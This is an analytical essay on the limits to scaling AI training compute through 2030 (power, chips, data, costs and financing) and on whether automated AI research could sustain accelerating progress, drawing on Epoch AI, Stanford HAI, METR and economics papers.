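In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, exceeding GPT-4's compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. It projected that electricity would be the tightest limit, followed by chips, and left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

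The table compares its projections with later measurements. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time of the forecast. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

| Quantity | Forecast for 2030 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1.1 GW in early 2026 |
| Power for AI data centres | About 30 GW in the US, ten times the 2023 level | 29.6 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, eight times the 2023 level |
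| AI chips | 100 million H100-equivalents available for training | About 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |

So far the forecast looks sound for training runs and too cautious for electricity. Grok 4 used about 2.5 times as much compute as fourfold growth from the largest runs of 2024 would have implied. At the same rate, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would follow in late 2029. But outsiders can't easily check whether training runs are still on trend. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as dataset size and training time for several of their largest models.

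Construction plans suggest that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until late 2028. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and it lists a Meta site that should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If those chips ran at 40% of their top speed for nine months, at the 16-bit precision common in 2024, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 70 times Grok 4's training compute, which is close to what that growth rate would require. However, construction could run late, and Meta may use the site for other work.

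In its 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI again concluded that scaling would probably continue through 2030. Google DeepMind, which builds AI models, commissioned the report.

### Electricity and the grid

The largest Llama 3 model trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute as that model did. Epoch AI assumed that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per watt, that less precise arithmetic would double that gain, and that runs would last three times as long. Under these assumptions, power has to grow only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

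That is more than five times the 1.1 GW at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. But the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that rate would reach 6 GW in 2028. Developers can also split a training run across several sites. In the 2024 forecast, the communication links between sites limited training runs much less than the electricity supply did.

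Total power is harder to keep doubling. Stanford HAI reports 29.6 GW for all AI data centres, which is close to New York State's peak demand. This estimate is based on chip sales, so it may include chips that are not yet installed. The total slightly more than doubled in 2025. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass 100 GW in 2027 and reach about 470 GW by the end of 2029, roughly the combined average output of all US power stations in 2023.

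More money can't easily speed up the growth of the power supply. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new US transmission line takes about ten, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Electrical transformers can take two years to arrive. The US added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year during the 2000s, and Epoch AI thought supplying data centres with much more than about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. Local opposition, such as the ballot defeats of November 2026, could add delays.

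The annual doubling will therefore probably end between 2027 and 2029. More efficient chips would reduce the effect, but work per watt has grown tenfold over the past decade, which is only about 26% a year.

### Chips and memory

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total tripled in 2025 to about 20 million, which means chipmakers added roughly 13 million that year. If annual sales grew 2.5-fold, they would add about 33 million in 2026. Even if sales then stayed at that level, the total would pass 100 million in 2028, ignoring chips that wear out.

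Even so, compute is in short supply, because people want to run models as well as train them. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. New hardware has partly eased the shortage. In November Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

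In 2024 the main bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year under these constraints. Since 2024, total computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year and chip speed 1.41-fold a year, which implies that the number of chips has grown by nearly 80% a year, towards the top of that range.

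The next bottleneck could be the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut the chips. In 2024, planned H100 production needed only about 5% of the suitable output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. If production grew 80% a year, it would need all of that output by about 2029. New factories would delay this, though Epoch AI expected output of the most advanced wafers to grow only 5% to 20% a year. Other companies' AI chips also need those wafers, which would bring the date forward. Once AI chips used all the suitable wafers, their production could grow only as fast as factories expanded. A disruption in Taiwan could also limit supply at any time.

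### Text and its substitutes

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. The training would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP (using C ≈ 6ND), or 150 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would reach that level in early 2029. At Llama 3's ratio of about 39 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at half that compute, about six months earlier. Stanford HAI cites an earlier Epoch AI projection that the text would run out between 2026 and 2032.

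The supply of text has lasted this long partly because four times the compute requires only about twice the data. Developers can also train on other kinds of data. Epoch AI's central guess is that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. At that rate, adding the world's images and video would allow runs about ten times larger, which is less than two years of growth at the recent pace. Nobody knows how much video would improve a model's reasoning. Because of this uncertainty and doubts about data quality and repeated use, the forecast's limit for data ranges from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the widest range for any input.

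A developer can also have one model write training text for the next. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, writing text good enough to train a model with ten times the compute would take about as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the total compute in this way would delay growth by about six months, which isn't prohibitive. It is less clear that the method works. Stanford HAI finds that mixing synthetic and real text can speed up training five- to tenfold but doesn't improve the final result, and sees no definitive evidence that synthetic text can replace real text in pre-training. Synthetic text has been more useful in later stages of training and in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the answers.

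The web will become a less useful source of training text, because AI systems now write about half of newly published articles, according to research that Stanford HAI cites. A shortage of text might therefore reduce the gains from pre-training from around 2029. Compute for reinforcement learning could still grow, because that method needs problems to solve more than text to imitate.

### How long a run can last

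A developer who wants to release a model on a fixed date can start training early, or wait and use better chips and methods. Suppose these improvements together multiply efficiency by g every year, and the developer can't adopt new ones during the run. A run that starts t years before the release then has effective compute proportional to

t × g^(−t)

This is greatest when t = 1/ln g. Epoch AI uses annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year.

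Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer every year since 2020, slightly slower than the rate since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that they will reach the economic limit on their length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute since 2018 would have been about 2.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by buying more chips, but they would then reach the limits on electricity and money sooner.

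Communication delays eventually limit the size of a training run too. A model processes text in batches, and each batch has to pass through its layers in order. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size, further increases barely improve learning. The 2024 forecast put the resulting limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, runs wouldn't reach even the lower figure until late 2031.

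### What the economy can pay

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Estimates for 2026 have since gone up. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion for the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, though it may count more firms. The table shows spending if it kept growing 77% a year, alongside the financial analysts' forecasts that Vanguard reports.

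| Year | Four firms, growing 77% a year | Hyperscalers, according to Vanguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.12 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

Analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. Their recent forecasts have been too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). But their forecasts would have to be too low by a factor of six for the 77% trend to last until 2030.

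Epoch AI puts $1 trillion a year at about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of world output. By that measure, $7.12 trillion would be over a fifth of the US economy today and almost 7% of the world's. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $7.12 trillion would buy about 140 GW in one year, nearly five times all the AI capacity at the end of 2025. The same article says that meeting McKinsey's projection of data-centre demand in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion in total, which four companies would spend in a single year under the extrapolation.

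AI revenue is much smaller but growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was near $70 billion. If both are right, the two companies together earn about a sixth of what the hyperscalers are investing. The hyperscalers also earn money from AI through advertising and cloud services, so this comparison overstates the gap between AI revenue and investment.

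If the four firms' spending followed the 77% trend and everything they bought lasted five years, they would have to write off about $3.1 trillion in 2030, before paying for electricity or staff. To cover that, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would have to grow 2.2-fold a year for four years. Such growth is conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, but $3.1 trillion is about 5% of all the wages and salaries in the world. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a substantial share of the world's work.

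The limit on what companies can pay from their own earnings is much closer. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow about 23%. In June Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares.

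So far outside investors have been willing to make up the difference. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. Most of the money pays for chips that Anthropic leases, and the chip designer Broadcom promises to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion with this protection and demanded 8.5% on a riskier portion without it. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But the guarantees only shift risk to suppliers that profit from the boom, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt borrowers and guarantors together.

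The leading developers' compute can also grow faster than the world's total for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, they will need all of it by the middle of 2029. According to Epoch AI, fourfold growth after that would require capital spending to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The date is uncertain, but it is close to the dates for electricity, wafers and text, so developers may reach several limits at about the same time.

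### Earlier predictions that growth would end

Forecasters have predicted limits on compute growth before. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Ryan Carey replied the same year, in an article for the research group AI Impacts, that rising costs would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated that if the trend continued, by about 2026 a single training run would cost more than US annual GDP. They concluded that costs, chip shortages and engineering difficulties would prevent developers from relying on compute alone for another decade of progress.

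They were right that the trend couldn't last. Epoch AI found evidence that growth in frontier training compute slowed to about fourfold a year around 2018, even earlier than Carey expected. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of OpenAI's chart, used roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. Had the old trend continued from there, the largest training run would have used about 3 × 10^31 FLOP by the time Grok 4 appeared, tens of thousands of times more than Grok 4 used. Lohn and Musser were also right that developers would need better methods as well as more compute.

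But an argument that compute can't grow 11.5-fold a year doesn't rule out fourfold growth, and large increases continued after these warnings. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. At the measured growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run would have risen only about 80-fold over those years, and investors were willing to pay for that increase.

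The present warnings deserve more weight because spending is now large relative to the whole economy. In 2018 developers could multiply their budgets a thousandfold with no noticeable effect on national accounts. According to Epoch AI, investment in US computing infrastructure, including data centres and networks, reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. Slower growth would also delay a limit by only a few years. If the limit is a million times present compute, 11.5-fold annual growth reaches it in under six years and fourfold growth in ten.

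### The limits of physics

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. An H100 draws 700 watts and can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^(−13) joules. If an operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would still use more than 200,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap would take about 50 years at the 28% annual improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI measured between 2010 and 2024. Ordinary silicon transistors will probably stop improving well before then. Designs that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than this minimum.

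Chips can still improve a lot before they reach these distant limits, but not enough to sustain fourfold annual growth in compute for many more years. If a chip invented tomorrow did a thousand times as much work per watt, developers who quadrupled their compute every year would use up the gain in five years.

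## What happens to progress when the inputs grow more slowly

If developers can no longer multiply their power, chips and budgets, the power law seems to guarantee slower progress. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the power law, each further equal gain requires multiplying the inputs.
2. Progress has been steady because developers have multiplied their inputs year after year.
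3. Nobody can keep multiplying the inputs for ever.
4. Progress must therefore slow.

An equal gain here means an equal percentage cut in the reducible loss.

The first premise follows mathematically from the form of the law. The multiplication almost certainly has to stop, because compute growing fourfold a year would reach even a limit a trillion times today's level in 20 years. The rest is empirical. Researchers have confirmed the power law only over a limited range, and the growth of inputs is a historical trend that has already changed once, around 2018.

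The conclusion also depends on an assumption not on the list, that nothing else makes up for the missing inputs, as better algorithms or a larger exponent could.

Even with that assumption, the argument doesn't establish a date or a final level of ability, because it is equally valid whether compute can grow another thousandfold or another millionfold. In the first case, fourfold annual growth lasts five years and the reducible loss falls by 71%, using the refit's κ of 0.178. In the second, the growth lasts ten years and the reducible loss falls by 91%.

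### Putting time into the law

Suppose compute grows by a factor of g every year. After t years, compute is g^t times its starting level, so the reducible loss is g^(−κt) times its starting level. Exponential growth in compute therefore lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage every year, at a rate proportional to ln g.

Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds another every year. The first tenfold increase takes 9 years, the second takes 90 and the third takes 900. If κ is 0.178, the first halving of the reducible loss takes 48 years and the second takes almost 2,400.

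Compute could also stop growing while algorithms keep improving. Effective compute would then grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold. Since ln 3/ln 12 is 0.44, progress would continue at 44% of its recent pace.

| Annual growth in compute | Annual gain from algorithms | Pace of progress | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 100% | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 72% | 2.2 |
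| 2 times | 1.7 times | 50% | 3.1 |
| None | 3 times | 44% | 3.5 |

The third row accounts for the compute researchers need to find and test better algorithms. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, a developer who doubles compute every year instead of quadrupling it progresses at half the old pace rather than 72% of it.

### A constant budget with improving efficiency

Lu models a developer who spends the same physical resources, measured as power multiplied by time, every year. The developer gets more compute from them only because efficiency keeps doubling. If efficiency doubles r times a year, it is 2^(rt) times its starting level after t years. Adding up the compute from every year, and counting the compute from before the start as one year's worth, gives the reducible loss as a share of its starting level:

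X(t) = [1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2)]^(−κ)

The expression in square brackets is total compute as a multiple of the starting amount. If efficiency never improves, it is 1 + t. The table shows the results after ten years for the κ of 0.063 that Lu uses and the refit's 0.178.

| Efficiency | Total compute | Cut in reducible loss, κ = 0.063 | Cut in reducible loss, κ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 11 times | 14% | 35% |
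| Doubles every two years | 90 times | 25% | 55% |
| Doubles every six months | 760,000 times | 57% | 91% |

Doubling every two years is the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Epoch AI's estimates for algorithms and hardware together imply a doubling roughly every six months. Lu doesn't commit to one rate. He cites a 16-month doubling in the efficiency of training image classifiers and a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of running a model of a given ability, which would be about four doublings a year. He warns that these figures measure different things.

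In the long run, X(t) halves every 1/(κr) years, so a constant budget still produces exponential progress as long as efficiency keeps doubling. With κ at 0.178, each halving takes about 11 years if efficiency doubles every two years, and just under three years if it doubles every six months. Using the same model, Lu's earlier paper, *The Race to Efficiency*, estimates that a cut in loss that would take 3,000 years on unchanged hardware would take about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years.

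Lu's model counts compute from every past year as if it all went into the latest AI model, which makes its projections optimistic. A developer who reuses older models can keep some of that benefit, but one who trains each model from scratch in a one-year run can't. If efficiency doubled every two years, the second developer would have 32 times the original compute after ten years instead of 90, and the cuts in loss would be 20% and 46% instead of 25% and 55%. Without any doublings, its loss would not fall. Lu also assumes that the doublings arrive on schedule, although engineers and researchers have to produce them and need resources to do so.

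### Forecasts that include a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as something that compute produces. Their equation is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

In this model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ/A^b, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and b sets how much harder new ideas become to find. For that rate to stay constant, A^b has to grow as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/b times the growth rate of experimental compute.

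Halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the rate of algorithmic progress. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially alongside compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon is a power of effective compute, and that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

One test of the power law used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, because the models within each family differ in training compute but not much in training method. The horizon rose roughly as the 0.454th power of compute, so doubling it took about 4.6 times the compute. Most of these horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the curves flattened slightly at the top, so the test supports the power law only loosely.

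OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow around 2028. A model based on those projections predicts that an agent will have an even chance of completing a one-month task in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the pace halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

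The forecast is sensitive to both the shape of the curve and the starting trend. If the slight flattening in the test is real, the delay for a one-week task grows from two years to seven. But the horizon has been doubling faster than every seven months, the rate Whitfill and colleagues started from. If it doubles every four months from METR's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach one month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. That is before the projected slowdown, so month-long tasks would not be delayed, although horizons that long are hard to measure. Longer tasks and higher reliability would still come later than the trend suggests.

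Toby Ord expects the slowdown to come sooner, and predicted in the discussion thread on his scaling series that it would be appreciable from 2027. That would fit his explanation of why the first gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took little compute.

Other forecasters expect progress to speed up over the same period. The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its timelines in November 2026. He disagrees with the group and puts the chance of a system in 2027 that can fully automate AI research somewhat below 50%, so the group's estimate is presumably about 50% or higher.

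These forecasts depend heavily on whether AI systems can take over AI research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or artificial, wouldn't speed it up. When they allow for human labour, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't model AI systems that do research, and say that their forecast would no longer apply if such systems could drive progress without more compute.

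### When automated research would sustain itself

AI systems that improve AI form a feedback loop, since a better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce an even better model. But progress may not accelerate for long if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Its results imply that steady growth in technology takes ever more research effort.

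Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the loop would have to be to overcome this. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
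- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained per unit of proportional growth in algorithmic efficiency

Research effort includes the compute used for experiments as well as the work of people and AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. The third quantity is about 6.5, so the product exceeds one if each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

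Gaining one point through better algorithms takes roughly a 15% improvement in efficiency. With a return to research of 1, researchers must then put in about 15% more effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Progress speeds up if the better model adds more than 15% to research effort, and slows if it adds less, unless the developer adds people or compute.

In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by efficiency. After ten points, efficiency grows about 53% faster than at the start if each point adds 20% to research effort, but about 41% more slowly if each point adds 9%. If research effort stops growing, efficiency rises by equal amounts each year, so each further tenfold gain takes ten times as long as the one before.

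*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a closely related condition as a reproduction number, a term best known from epidemics. Progress becomes self-amplifying when the system crosses a critical boundary, which doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A very capable model could still fall short of that boundary if the remaining improvements were hard enough to find.

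### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity now rises by about 9% per point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its models made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below it.

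The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. The table shows the recalculated threshold for three published estimates of that rate, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed from each index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
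| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

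The writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Different estimates of how much AI helps could explain this gap. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

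According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He expects each increase in ability to speed up research by less than the one before, and he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. In the same debate, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending.

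### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR published evidence against his claim that progress wasn't accelerating. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

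METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, and guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Steady growth in training compute would explain continued progress but not a faster pace. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' ability. This can be compatible with METR's view, because more spending on experiments could speed up research without appearing in the training figures.

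The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

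Staff gave much larger figures for their own productivity. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Doubling research effort would meet the 15% threshold if the new model were less than about five index points better. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

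Coding figures have the same weakness. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If coding took a fifth of a project's time, automating all of it would make the project only 1.25 times as fast.

### Whether faster research could replace growth in compute

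Automated research could prevent a slowdown even if it could not sustain its own acceleration. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve twelvefold a year, up from threefold, to maintain the recent pace of progress.

METR's range includes cases that meet that requirement and cases that don't. Suppose the old pace corresponded to twelvefold growth in effective compute a year and Anthropic's compute still grows fourfold a year. If the pace has doubled, effective compute is growing 144-fold a year, so algorithms and other improvements contribute 36-fold. They could more than replace the growth in compute. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, they contribute about eightfold, which isn't enough.

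This comparison assumes that research would continue at the same speed without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, and 10% for final training runs. If a thousand automated researchers have to share the same processors, many of their ideas will wait to be tested. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in larger training runs, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch to transformers. Automated researchers might therefore find good methods that developers lack the compute to use.

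People could remain a bottleneck too. METR found that Anthropic staff mainly used AI as an assistant and that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Data may also run short in fields where computers can't check synthetic examples, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

Uneven automation could produce a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by just under half, and further improvements to that part save almost nothing. Progress then depends on the part that AI hasn't improved. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks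 changed several times during the assessment.

Even a self-sustaining loop would take time to complete each cycle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this time the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. If no generation could take less than a month, because developers still had to train and test each model, at most 12 would fit into a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, since each generation could improve on the last by a larger factor.
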